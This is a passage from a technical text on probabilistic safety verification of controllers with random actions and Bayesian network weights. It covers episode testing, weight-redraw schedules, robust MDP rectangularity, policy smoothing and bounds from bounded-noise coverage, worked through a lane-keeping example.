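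The same split is also conservative when the noises are known to be independent. Multiplying the two probabilities of staying within the shares, instead of using the Fréchet bound, lowers the bound on the failure probability only from 6.35 to 6.25 percent. Nearly all of the gap to 0.27 percent comes from counting every noise value that exceeds its share as a failure, even when the other noise offsets it.

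The gap becomes much larger over ten steps. If a and w may depend on each other in any way within a step, but the pair is independent of the past, each step multiplies the safety probability by at least 0.9365. This gives a proved bound of 0.52 after ten steps, while the true value under independence is 0.973. If the steps may also depend on each other, adding up the ten failure bounds gives a proved safety probability of only about 0.37.

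In this example, the bound loosens far less if only independence between steps is in doubt. If a and w are independent within each step but different steps may be related, the union bound over ten steps gives a failure probability of at most 2.70 percent, compared with 2.67 percent for independent steps. The difference is small because failures are rare and no offset carries over from one step to the next.

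All these bounds assume that the separate distributions are correct, but an opponent who chooses the disturbance need not follow the distribution assumed for it. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the bounds for sums to the case where the separate distributions may be somewhat wrong.

### Testing complete episodes

An engineer can run the whole system many times and record only whether each episode succeeds, without modelling how the noises are related. If the episodes are independent and start under the same random conditions, the number of failures has a binomial distribution, even if action noise, plant noise and sensor errors depend on one another within an episode and the process is not Markov.

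If the true failure probability were 0.1 percent or more, the chance that n episodes all succeed would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 2,995. So 2,995 episodes without a failure establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.1 percent. If one episode fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 episodes in total for the same conclusion.

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) described an early application to Bayesian neural networks in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They trained the networks to steer a simulated car from camera images and chose the number of runs with a formula like the one from Hoeffding's inequality. That formula gives 738 runs for an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

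In one test, on a roundabout, they compared three ways of approximating the posterior. Across all weather conditions, the network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed within the safety boundaries with an estimated probability of 0.766, and the one trained with variational inference with 0.91. The third network used Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and was the only one with a perfect score in its training conditions. Its overall estimate was 0.58, or 0.87 without rain.

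These results do not show how safe a BNN is when it samples its actions, because the car deterministically took the steering class with the highest predicted probability. Michelmore and colleagues used the spread over the weights to measure confidence, for example to slow or stop the car when confidence was low. The same test would work for a controller that samples its weights, provided the test runs draw them the same way the deployed controller does.

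In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies that they could query but not inspect. They ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and noise setting, with random errors in both the observations and the executed actions. The errors in the executed actions count as plant noise. An episode fails if the policy misses its objective or exceeds a safety budget, so some unsafe behaviour is allowed, unlike in the reach-avoid problem.

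GS and colleagues require independent starting states and fresh noise for every episode, with no randomness carried over between episodes. They then use the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives an upper limit on the failure probability that is valid for any number of episodes. With no failures in N episodes and confidence 1 − δ, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/N). To get a limit of 5 percent with 90 percent confidence, 45 episodes are enough if none fail, but 306 are needed if ten fail.

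Without noise, one policy in a navigation task failed in 2.9 percent of episodes, with an upper confidence limit of 3.3 percent, and met the 5 percent requirement. It still met the requirement with the larger of two levels of Gaussian noise on its actions, failing in 3.0 percent of episodes. With the smaller level of noise on its observations only, it failed in 39 percent. GS and colleagues tested each policy in nine such settings, so they divided the permitted error probability by nine. By the union bound, all nine limits hold simultaneously with 90 percent confidence, even if the results for different settings are dependent.

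They also tested delayed actions. A recursion would have to include the pending commands in its state, but a test of complete episodes can stay the same. For the same reason, such tests can check an independence assumption. In the lane example, the expected number of failures in 100 ten-step runs is about 3 if the noises are independent and about 28 if they are perfectly correlated.

The guarantee applies only under the test conditions. A failure probability below 0.1 percent is an average over the tested starting states. If one start in 2,000 always leads to a crash, the system can still meet the 0.1 percent requirement, but the worst-case reach-avoid probability over those starts is zero. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) likewise limits its statistical bounds to the distribution from which the test episodes are drawn.

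The episodes must also be independent. Three thousand flights on one calm afternoon sample the weather only once, and three thousand simulations with the same seed are copies of one run. A simulator that draws a and w separately also omits any dependence between them in the real system, however many episodes it runs. Physical tests include that dependence, but thousands of them are expensive. Lechner and colleagues also argue that simulated runs, being finite, cannot establish safety over unlimited time, and that 99.9 percent safety is not enough when millions of vehicles are on the road.

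Testing in several environments removes part of the restriction. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the environment as random. In one example, an agent slips with some probability as it moves, and that probability differs between tasks. The guarantee applies to a new, unseen task and covers both the random choice of test tasks and the randomness of the runs within each task. The new task must still come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so tests on wet and dry roads give no guarantee for ice.

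## Weight uncertainty: redrawn at each step or held for the episode

Action noise and plant noise take new values at every step, but a controller can keep one draw of its network weights for many steps. The same weight distribution can therefore give different success probabilities, depending on how often the controller redraws the weights.

Methods that randomise an agent's weights to help it explore during training differ in how often they redraw the noise. In *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017), Fortunato, Azar and colleagues added noise to the weights of agents that learn to play Atari games. Their version of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, draws new noise before every action. Their version of A3C, which learns a policy directly, keeps each draw for several steps. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), the agent perturbs its weights at the start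 of each episode and holds them until it ends. If the agent returns to a state during the episode, it takes the same action again, which an agent with action noise almost never does.

### Averaging at every step or once per run

Let Q_θ denote the kernel with the weights fixed at θ, which averages only over action noise and plant noise. If the controller redraws its weights at each step, the closed-loop kernel is the average of Q_θ over p(θ), and the backward recursion applies unchanged.

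If the controller draws its weights once, independently of the starting state, and holds them for N steps, the distribution over trajectories is

∫ Q_θ(dx₁ | x₀) Q_θ(dx₂ | x₁) … Q_θ(dx_N | x_{N−1}) p(dθ).

The average over the weights now covers the whole product instead of each factor separately. Let P_θ(x) be the reach-avoid probability with the weights fixed at θ. The success probability is its average:

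P(x) = ∫ P_θ(x) p(dθ).

The state alone is no longer Markov, because earlier states contain information about θ, and θ affects what happens next.

### A bias that redrawing makes worse

Suppose the controller in the lane example also has a bias b that depends on its weights, so that u = −x + b + a and x′ = b + a + w. The bias is 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. The vehicle stays in its lane for one step with probability 0.9973 if b = 0 and 0.9772 if b = 0.5, so the overall probability is 0.9953.

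Over 100 steps, redrawn weights give a safety probability of 0.9953¹⁰⁰, or about 0.62. Held weights give

0.9 × 0.9973¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9772¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9 × 0.763 + 0.1 × 0.100 ≈ 0.70.

The difference follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input. The function q¹⁰⁰ is convex for q between 0 and 1, so averaging the 100-step probabilities gives at least as large a result as averaging the one-step probabilities and raising that average to the 100th power.

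Holding the weights concentrates failures in the one run in ten that has the bias, which usually fails. Redrawing them at each step exposes every run to the bias about ten times. With held weights, a long safe run is also evidence against the bias. After 100 safe steps, the probability of a bias falls from 10 to 1.4 percent, and the probability of failing at the next step falls from 0.47 to 0.30 percent. A kernel that depends only on the current offset cannot represent this change.

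Over ten steps, the safety probability is nearly the same whether the controller redraws its weights at each step (0.954) or holds them for the episode (0.955). If the controller draws new weights every ten steps, the safety probability over 100 steps is about 0.63.

### A drift that holding makes worse

The argument from Jensen's inequality works because, for fixed weights, the vehicle's chance of staying safe is the same in every safe state. The argument fails when errors build up.

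Let x′ = x + θ, where θ is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability and there is no other noise. The system starts at 0, is safe while |x| is at most 1.5, and runs for 10 steps. If θ is drawn once and held for the episode, the system moves in the same direction at every step. It reaches 1.5 or −1.5 after five steps and leaves the safe set at the sixth, so it always fails.

With weights redrawn at each step, many moves cancel. To fail, the system must at some point have made six more moves in one direction than in the other. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 56 end at or beyond +1.8, and another 11 reach +1.8 but end below it. By symmetry, 67 sequences also reach −1.8. No sequence reaches both, because that would take at least 18 steps. The failure probability is therefore 134/1024, or about 13 percent.

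Redrawing is the more cautious assumption in the lane example, but holding is more cautious here, so neither gives a valid lower bound in general. Which one is more cautious can depend on the requirement, even for the same system. Suppose x is the sideways position of a robot approaching a pillar, and the robot must get more than 1.5 to either side within ten steps, so leaving the interval now counts as success. The robot always gets clear if the weights are held, but has only a 13 percent chance of doing so if they are redrawn.

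The comparison is simpler in worst-case analysis, where an opponent picks the uncertain quantity. An opponent who may change it at every step does at least as well as one who must keep it fixed, because keeping it fixed is still allowed. The value with a changing choice is therefore a lower bound on the value with a fixed one, an observation that *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes from a 2005 paper by Iyengar. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates Iyengar's result that the two values are equal for reward problems in which the opponent's choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other.

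Network weights do not have that structure, because one weight vector determines the action in every state. An opponent who could change the weights at every step would alternate between left and right, keeping the robot in front of the pillar forever. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, similarly call it unrealistic to treat the weather as independent at each position of a drone, and warn that this assumption can make the results too pessimistic.

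### Adding the weights to the state

To restore the Markov property under held weights, we can add the weights to the state and give them an update that leaves them unchanged:

x′ = f(x, μ_θ(x) + σ_θ(x) ξ, w)  and  θ′ = θ.

The backward recursion then computes a value Vₖ(x, θ) for each pair of state and weights. The average over p(θ) comes only after all N steps, because averaging at an earlier step would amount to drawing new weights at that point.

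Mallik and Žikelić call this construction parameter flattening and apply it to plants with unknown parameters. They prove that, for each starting state and parameter value, every event has the same probability in the flattened system as in the original. Existing verification methods for systems without parameters therefore also apply to these plants.

They use it to extend certificates, which are functions of the state whose properties prove a probability bound. For safety with probability at least p, their certificate V(x, θ) must meet four conditions for every parameter value:

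- it is never negative;
- it is at most 1 at every starting state;
- it is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- wherever it is at most 1/(1 − p), its average after one step is no higher than its present value.

The last condition uses the same θ before and after the step. A second kind of certificate, for reaching a target, requires the average to fall by a fixed amount at each step until the system gets there.

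The controllers in this framework are deterministic functions of the state and the parameters. For reachability, this loses no generality when the controller can be chosen freely, since Mallik and Žikelić note that a deterministic controller suffices whenever any controller does. A trained controller that samples its actions fits the framework once its action noise is included in the plant's disturbance, as ξ is above. Mallik and Žikelić's algorithms also require polynomial models, so they cannot directly handle many networks, such as those with tanh activations.

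Their experiments use a one-dimensional random walk whose position changes at each step by a + u₁ + u₂r, where the action a is between 0 and 0.6, r is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25, and u₁ and u₂ are the parameters. The program divides the parameter values into those for which some controller reaches the target with probability at least 0.9 and those for which every controller avoids it with probability at least 0.1. With one of the two constraint solvers they tried, the program classified at least 85 percent of the parameter range in under two and a half minutes in each of three variants. When they required 87.5 percent, one variant exceeded the 15-minute limit with both solvers.

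One of their printed examples is wrong, so the avoidance results are worth checking. The example gives a safety certificate that increases with position and is meant to hold for every controller when u₂ = 1 and u₁ is between −0.25 and −0.125. But if the controller always picks a = 0.6 and u₁ is −0.125, the walk moves up by 0.225 per step on average. The certificate's average then rises too, which violates the fourth condition.

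### Every weight vector or the average one

A certificate that holds for all parameter values bounds the success probability at the worst value. In the lane example with held weights, the best such bound is 0.10, the 100-step safety probability with the bias. This bound holds for any distribution over the two biases, whereas the average over weights, 0.70, depends on their probabilities.

If each vehicle draws its weights once, at the factory, nine in ten vehicles have a safety probability of 0.76 and one in ten has 0.10, so none has 0.70. The average is useful to someone responsible for the whole fleet, but the owner of a biased vehicle needs the lower figure. With normally distributed weights, which are unbounded, a bound that holds for every weight vector is usually close to zero, because some weight vectors steer the vehicle straight out of the lane.

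A guarantee that holds for every fixed weight vector may also fail when the controller redraws its weights at each step. The robot is certain to get past the pillar if it keeps any one of its weight vectors for the whole episode, but it has only a 13 percent chance of doing so if it redraws. The weight sets of Lechner and colleagues cover both cases, because their condition allows a different weight vector from the set at every step.

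Badings and colleagues study the probability that randomly drawn parameters give a system that meets its requirement. This measure lies between the worst case and the average. In their example, a drone has to deliver a payload across a valley, and its designers might require a given reliability on at least 90 percent of days. If they required it in all weather, one rare storm could determine the result. If a fraction F of the weight vectors each succeed with probability at least λ, the average success probability over all weights is at least Fλ. In the lane example, F = 0.9 and λ = 0.76 give a lower bound of 0.68, close to the true average of 0.70.

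### The cost for a real network

The repair is exact but makes the state much larger. Wicker and colleagues test their method on a point mass with four state variables and two force components. A controller with a single hidden layer of 50 units has 352 weights and biases, so the enlarged state has 356 dimensions. Splitting the range of each of these 352 parameters into two cells gives 2³⁵², or about 10¹⁰⁶, combinations.

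Sampling avoids this because θ never changes during a run. An engineer can draw a weight vector, prove a lower bound for that fixed network in the original four dimensions, and repeat. With 600 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the success probability is at least the average of these bounds minus 0.05. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of weights. Badings and colleagues prove the same kind of independence for their quantity and demonstrate it on a drone model with 900 random parameters, where they check each sampled model separately. They report that several thousand samples give tight bounds across their benchmarks. The drawbacks of sampling are that the result holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty and that every sample needs its own verification run.

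### When the distribution is a belief

If a controller draws its weights with a random number generator, p(θ) is the actual distribution of those weights. The bound then applies to how often runs succeed, even if the posterior was a poor fit to the training data. But if the random weights belong to a learned model of the plant, the posterior represents the engineer's beliefs about the plant. The real plant behaves in only one way, while the bound averages over all the behaviors that are plausible given the data.

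Plant models can also use either schedule. Wicker and colleagues redraw at each step. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, train five networks on resampled data and predict each trajectory either by redrawing the network at each step or by keeping one throughout. They note that keeping one matches their assumption that the true plant does not change over time. It also separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because the spread among trajectories from the same network comes from plant noise and the differences between the networks' averages come from lack of data. In their experiments, how uncertainty was propagated had only a minor effect on performance compared with the choice of model. But they measured reward, which may be much less sensitive to the schedule than the probability of a rare failure.

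A bound relative to a posterior can rise because the posterior is narrower, even if the plant is unchanged. On one obstacle course, Wicker and colleagues obtained an average lower bound of 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference. They attribute the higher figure to variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty. The policies also differed, since each was learned with its own model, but the share of successful simulated runs was similar, at 0.789 and 0.832. Most of the gap disappeared when they chose new policies to maximise the bound, which gave average bounds of 0.789 and 0.762.

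The lane example shows the same effect if the bias comes from misaligned wheels instead of the controller. If an engineer lowers the believed probability of misalignment from 0.1 to 0.01, the 100-step figure rises from 0.70 to 0.76, but the vehicle's actual safety probability is still either 0.76 or 0.10, depending on its wheels.

Shared data create a further problem when the controller is built using the plant model, because an error in the model then also affects the controller. Wicker and colleagues use the policy to collect data, update the plant model with the data, and then use the model to improve the policy. Chua and colleagues let the controller plan directly with the learned model.

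Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the vehicle by d at each step, and the recordings give an estimate of d + e. The controller steers against this estimate, and the plant model used for verification includes it too. In the model, the steering correction cancels the estimated push, so x′ = a + w and the 100-step safety probability is 0.76. For the real vehicle, x′ = −e + a + w. If e is 0.5, the true probability is 0.10.

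A posterior for d that reflects how limited the recordings are would include this possibility. If the controller's only information about the plant comes from those recordings, the engineer can then draw d independently of the controller's weights and hold it fixed for the whole run. Testing each sampled controller on the plant model used to train it would hide the error again. New recordings that were not used to train the controller or the plant model can reveal the error.

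## Random actions against a disturbance that is chosen, not drawn

In most of the calculations so far, the plant noise w had a distribution. Sometimes an engineer knows only that w lies in some set, such as all gusts below a given strength, or that the plant's transition law is one of several candidates. A worst-case bound then assumes that an opponent chooses w or the law. If the policy is random, the bound depends on whether the opponent chooses before or after the controller samples its action.

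### The gust game

A vehicle has to pass an obstacle, and its policy steers left or right with probability 1/2 each. A gust blocks one side. The vehicle is safe if it takes the open side and crashes otherwise.

If the opponent must choose the gust before the controller draws its action, the vehicle is safe with probability 1/2 whichever side the gust blocks, so picking the side at random doesn't help the opponent. If the opponent sees the action first, the gust always blocks the side the controller picked, and the probability of safety is 0. It is also 0 for any deterministic policy, even if the opponent moves first, because worst-case analysis assumes that the opponent knows the policy and can predict the action.

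To compare the two orders in general, let g(u, w) be the probability of success after action u and disturbance w. In the backward recursion this is Vₖ₋₁(f(x, u, w)). The two bounds are

- min_w E_u[ g(u, w) ] if the opponent picks before the draw;
- E_u[ min_w g(u, w) ] if the opponent picks after seeing the action.

The second bound is never larger than the first. For any fixed disturbance w₀ and every action u, min_w g(u, w) ≤ g(u, w₀). Averaging over the actions gives E_u[ min_w g(u, w) ] ≤ E_u[ g(u, w₀) ]. This holds for every w₀, including the one that minimizes the right-hand side, so E_u[ min_w g(u, w) ] ≤ min_w E_u[ g(u, w) ].

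When the minima exist, the two bounds are equal exactly when one disturbance is the worst for almost every action the policy might sample. For example, if the only danger is a ditch on the right, the strongest gust to the right is the worst whatever the controller does. A bound for an opponent who reacts to the action is always valid for one who picks first, but a bound that assumes the opponent picks first can be badly wrong if the opponent reacts, as in the game.

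The difference is smaller in the lane example. Suppose w can be anything between −0.8 and 0.8, while the action noise a is still normal with standard deviation 0.3. An opponent who must choose w before seeing a does best with 0.8 or −0.8, which makes the vehicle leave its lane with probability 0.98 percent per step. An opponent who sees a first can give w the same sign, which doubles the probability to 1.96 percent. The probability of staying in the lane for ten steps is 0.906 against the first opponent and 0.820 against the second.

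### Choosing a law for each state, or for each state and action

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) is one whose transition law is known only to lie in a set 𝒫. Most results require 𝒫 to be rectangular, meaning a product of smaller sets from which the opponent picks separately. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) define the two common versions of rectangularity for finitely many states and actions in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

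The set is SA-rectangular if

𝒫 = ∏₍ₓ,ᵤ₎ 𝒫(x, u),

where each 𝒫(x, u) is a set of distributions over the next state. The opponent picks one distribution for every pair of state and action, and no pick restricts another.

The set is S-rectangular if

𝒫 = ∏ₓ 𝒫(x),

where each member of 𝒫(x) is a list with one next-state distribution for every action available in x. The opponent picks one list per state. Picks at different states don't restrict each other, but the distributions within a list may be tied together. Every SA-rectangular set is also S-rectangular, because 𝒫(x) can be the set of all possible lists.

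In the gust game, 𝒫(x) contains two lists. In one, steering left leads to a crash and steering right leads to safety. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. This set is S-rectangular but not SA-rectangular. The smallest SA-rectangular set that contains it has four lists, including one in which both actions lead to a crash. A policy that steers left with probability p has a worst-case probability of safety of min(p, 1 − p) under the original set and 0 under the larger one.

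For a given policy, the two kinds of set lead to the two orders of minimum and expectation. Under S-rectangularity, the recursion takes one minimum over lists, outside the average over actions:

Vₖ(x) = min over lists in 𝒫(x) of Σᵤ π(u | x) Σₓ′ T(x′ | x, u) Vₖ₋₁(x′).

Under SA-rectangularity, the minimum moves inside the sum over u. The value is then an average of each action's worst-case value, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Randomising therefore never improves the best guaranteed value. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) accordingly write the SA-rectangular recursion as a maximum over single actions in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

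Randomising can help under S-rectangularity, but the wrong probabilities can make the guarantee worse. Suppose the side without the gust is always safe, while the side with the gust is safe with probability 0.9 if it is the left and 0.2 if it is the right. Always steering left guarantees safety with probability 0.9. Steering left with probability 8/9 raises the guarantee to about 0.911, the best possible value. A fair coin guarantees 0.6, because the opponent sends the gust to the right.

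An inventory example from Wang and colleagues shows why the choice of set matters outside games. A shop orders stock before it learns the day's demand. The distribution of demand is uncertain and may depend on the current stock, but customers don't respond to the size of the order, so the set is S-rectangular. An SA-rectangular set would also allow demand to be low whenever the order is large and high whenever the order is small. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same example and call the SA-rectangular version unrealistic.

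### What each side remembers

Over a longer run, the result also depends on what the controller and the opponent remember. Suppose the vehicle passes the same obstacle on each of ten laps, and a crash ends the run. The table gives the probability of completing all ten laps against the worst opponent of each kind.

| Policy | Gust fixed for all laps | Gust picked each lap, from past laps only | Gust picked each lap, after the action |
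|---|---|---|---|
| New coin toss each lap | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 0 |
| One coin toss, kept for all laps | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A vehicle that gets past a fixed gust once has found the open side and should keep using it. But if the opponent can move the gust between laps, a vehicle that stays on that side will fail on the second lap. A BNN controller that holds its weights for the whole run can behave like the policy in the second row, and one that redraws them during the run can behave like the policy in the first.

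The backward recursion gives 1/1024 for the best policy, which is too low when the gust is fixed. Wang and colleagues determine when such failures occur. In their framework, each side may use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. This gives nine pairings, which they examine for four kinds of model, with discounted rewards and no time limit. The recursion gives the best guaranteed value

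- in all nine pairings if the set is SA-rectangular;
- in all nine if the set is S-rectangular and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and the controller may randomise;
- in seven if the set is S-rectangular but not convex and the controller may randomise;
- in six if the set is S-rectangular and the controller has to be deterministic.

The six pairings that work in every model are those in which the opponent has at least as much information as the controller. The others can fail because the controller can learn about the opponent and exploit what it learns. In the counterexample for a fixed opponent, one side gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. The controller tries a side at random, then keeps it or switches depending on the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns about 3.84 on average, while the recursion gives 0. A vehicle can learn in this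 way from a success but not from a crash.

Convexity removes this advantage. In the ten-lap game, it lets the opponent commit to a law under which the gust blocks a random side on each lap, independently of earlier laps. The controller then learns nothing from past laps, and no policy can guarantee more than 1/1024.

A deterministic controller can also get its randomness from the plant. In another counterexample, the system first passes through one of two states with equal probability, and the controller uses that state to decide which action to take later. An opponent who sees only the current state and time can't predict that action, but one who also remembers the earlier state can.

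Wang and colleagues also prove that the recursion never gives more than the best value the controller can guarantee, whatever each side remembers. This bound may not hold for a particular policy. Against an opponent who moves the gust between laps, the policy with a single coin toss succeeds with probability 0, below the recursion's 1/1024.

A trained policy therefore needs its own recursion. In the 2026 lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Julien Grand-Clément considers opponents who remember everything and can change the law at every step. If the policy depends only on the current state, memory gives no advantage to an opponent who sees that state. Whether or not the opponent also sees the action, the worst case is the same as for a fixed law from the corresponding rectangular set. The result is for discounted rewards, but it extends to a finite horizon if the state includes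 the number of steps left. One backward pass that takes a minimum at each state then gives the exact worst case.

Memory becomes useful again if the opponent must choose before seeing even the current state. In Grand-Clément's example, the best policy guarantees 5/16 by changing its action probabilities after the first step, while the best policy that keeps them fixed over time guarantees 3/10.

Sets that aren't rectangular are also harder to analyse. If one unknown friction coefficient affects the plant everywhere, the laws at different states can't be chosen independently. For general sets of this kind, finding the worst fixed law is NP-hard even for a given deterministic policy. Allowing a different friction coefficient at each state makes the set S-rectangular but usually lowers the bound.

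Later work deals mainly with learning and long-run rewards. Li, Wang and Si show that, for a family of S-rectangular sets built around an estimated law, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. An earlier bound grew with the square of that number. Lu and colleagues prove similar guarantees for long-run average reward under both kinds of rectangularity. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) drops rectangularity and studies a controller with memory against a single fixed law.

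### Policy smoothing

An attacker can also interfere with what the controller observes. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed a defence in which the controller adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy, so even a deterministic network produces random actions. The square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the attacker's perturbations over the whole episode may not exceed a budget B. The attacker can base each perturbation on everything that has happened so far, including earlier noise, but must choose it before the controller draws the current noise.

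The method came from image classification, where the attacker acts only once. A fixed perturbation shifts the Gaussian noise without changing its shape. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, identifies the event whose probability falls most under the shift. This argument fails in an episode. If the attacker perturbs the second observation only when the first noise value was positive, half of the joint distribution stays in place, so the result is not a shifted Gaussian.

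Kumar and colleagues show that for any event and any randomised attacker, some deterministic attacker makes the event no more likely than the randomised one does. They then compare every deterministic attacker with a simple one, who spends the whole budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. Let Γ be the set of trajectories whose density under the simple attack is at most q times their density without an attack. Their adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to any event that is at least as likely as Γ without an attack. Under any adaptive attack within the budget, such an event is at least as likely as Γ is under the simple attack.

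Choosing q so that Γ has probability p without an attack makes Γ easy to describe: it contains the trajectories on which the first noisy coordinate is below a threshold. An event with probability at least p without an attack therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.99, the guarantee is 0.908 if B = σ and 0.628 if B = 2σ. The formula is the same as for a single perturbation, so adapting to earlier noise doesn't make the worst case any worse.

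The event can be success in a reach-avoid problem, and the proof holds without the Markov property. One of the experiments was a reachability problem, in which a car had to reach its destination within 999 steps. Kumar and colleagues estimated the performance without an attack from 10,000 episodes, so their guarantees hold with 95 percent confidence. In a pole-balancing task and a one-round version of the video game Pong, the guaranteed average reward was higher than undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The guarantees did not scale to full games of Pong.

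The order of play matters here too. Suppose the controller fails only when the noisy observation falls in one of many thin, closely spaced bands, which together have probability 0.01. An attacker who sees the current noise can always push the observation into the nearest band, so the success probability falls from 0.99 to 0, as in the gust game.

Later methods changed how the bound is computed or trained the policy to improve it. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes two of them. CROP (2022) can certify single actions as well as total reward, and ReCePS (2024) bounds expected reward by convex optimisation and covers other measures of attack size. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to tolerate larger perturbations, using the adaptive lemma. Li, Panda and Xiang bound a measure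 of reward that penalises risk. They found that some risk aversion in training generally raised the guarantees, but too much lowered them. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, their measure increases with the success probability, so it ranks policies the same way.

### Choosing the model

The choice of bound depends on whether the physical disturbance can respond to the sampled action within the same step. If it can't, the minimum belongs outside the expectation and the set is S-rectangular. A natural gust is an example, since the weather doesn't depend on the controller's random numbers. If it can, the minimum belongs inside the expectation and the set should be SA-rectangular. An example is another driver who sees the vehicle start to turn and moves to block it.

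Whether the other driver can react to the vehicle's action within the same step can depend on the length of the step. The driver can't react within a hundredth of a second but can easily do so within two seconds. With short steps, the reaction comes at a later step, when the vehicle's movement is already part of the state. An attacker who can predict the controller's random numbers, for example because the software always starts from the same seed, counts as seeing the action.

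The two bounds may be equal even if the disturbance can't respond. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car at an intersection, where turning left, turning right and going straight lead to different surroundings. If nothing is known about how the conditions on these roads are related, all of them may be dangerous at once, and the set is already SA-rectangular. Randomising then can't raise the guaranteed probability. The bound with the minimum inside the expectation is valid whether or not the disturbance responds, so the engineer can use it without knowing which case applies.

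## Treating random actions as a bounded worst-case disturbance

In the gust game, an opponent chose the plant's disturbance because nobody knew its distribution. An engineer can also let an opponent choose the action noise, even though the controller's software sets the noise distribution. The usual reason is that many verification tools can handle a disturbance from a bounded set, but few can average over a neural network's sampled actions. The tool proves safety for every noise value in the set, and the engineer accounts separately for values outside it.

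### The coverage argument

Let 𝒜 be a bounded set of action noise values, and let c be its coverage, the probability that a lies in 𝒜. Fix a state x with k steps left, and let g(a, w) be the probability of success once both noises have acted. If a and w are independent of each other and of the past, the law of total probability gives

Vₖ(x) = c · E[ g(a, w) | a ∈ 𝒜 ] + (1 − c) · E[ g(a, w) | a ∉ 𝒜 ].

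The second term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The first term still averages over the action noise. To replace that average with a worst case, we use the chain

E_w[ min_{a∈𝒜} g(a, w) ] ≤ min_{a∈𝒜} E_w[ g(a, w) ] ≤ E[ g(a, w) | a ∈ 𝒜 ].

The left term is the expected worst-case safety, where the opponent picks the action a after seeing the plant noise. The middle term is the worst-case expected safety, where the opponent picks a before seeing the noise. The right term is the true average over the actions in the set.

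The first inequality is the earlier comparison between an opponent who chooses before a random draw and one who chooses after it, with the roles of the action and the disturbance exchanged. The second inequality holds because a and w are independent, so w has the same distribution for every value of a. The true average is therefore an average of E_w[ g(a, w) ] over the actions in 𝒜, which is at least the minimum of E_w[ g(a, w) ] over those actions.

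Multiplying the left or middle term by c gives a lower bound on Vₖ(x). To cover a whole run, we apply the argument at each step of the recursion, using the previous step's bound in place of the exact value. Averages and minima both preserve order, so the result never exceeds the true probability. If a tool proves that an N-step run succeeds with probability at least p against every choice of action noise in 𝒜, the real system succeeds with probability at least cᴺp. Runs that reach the goal early need fewer factors of c, which allows a slightly better bound.

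If a and w may depend on each other, one can subtract the missing probability instead. Let m(w) be the minimum of g(a, w) over 𝒜. Whenever a is in 𝒜, g(a, w) is at least m(w), and m(w) is never above 1, so

E[ g(a, w) ] ≥ E[ m(w) ] − (1 − c).

This holds for any dependence, but only when the opponent sees the plant noise. For a run of N steps, the engineer subtracts N(1 − c) from the run's worst-case probability.

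The same union bound can be used to choose the set. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) and *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) both describe this for plant noise, as a baseline for comparison with their own methods. Each of the N steps is allowed a probability δ/N of exceeding the noise limits, so the noise stays within them for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. For action noise with standard deviation 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the limit is ±0.99 for 10 steps and ±1.33 for 1,000. The limit grows slowly with the horizon, but in the lane example ±1.33 leaves almost no room for plant noise.

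### The lane example

In the lane example, x′ = a + w, and the vehicle is safe while |x| is at most 1.5. Limiting the action noise to ±0.9 (three standard deviations) gives a coverage of 0.9973.

If the opponent fixes the action noise first, the worst choice is 0.9 or −0.9. With a = 0.9, the vehicle leaves its lane on the right when w exceeds 0.6 (1.5 standard deviations), and this happens with probability 0.067. The probability of leaving on the left is negligible. The bound is therefore 0.9973 × 0.933 = 0.931.

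If the action noise may depend on the plant noise w, the worst-case action noise always acts in the same direction as w. The vehicle is then safe only when |w| is at most 0.6, which has probability 0.866. Multiplying by the coverage of 0.9973 lowers the bound to 0.864. The true one-step probability is 0.9973, which equals the coverage only because both limits happen to be three standard deviations.

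Since no offset carries over between steps, the ten-step bounds are the tenth powers of these figures: 0.49 and 0.23, compared with a true probability of 0.973. Other limits give different results:

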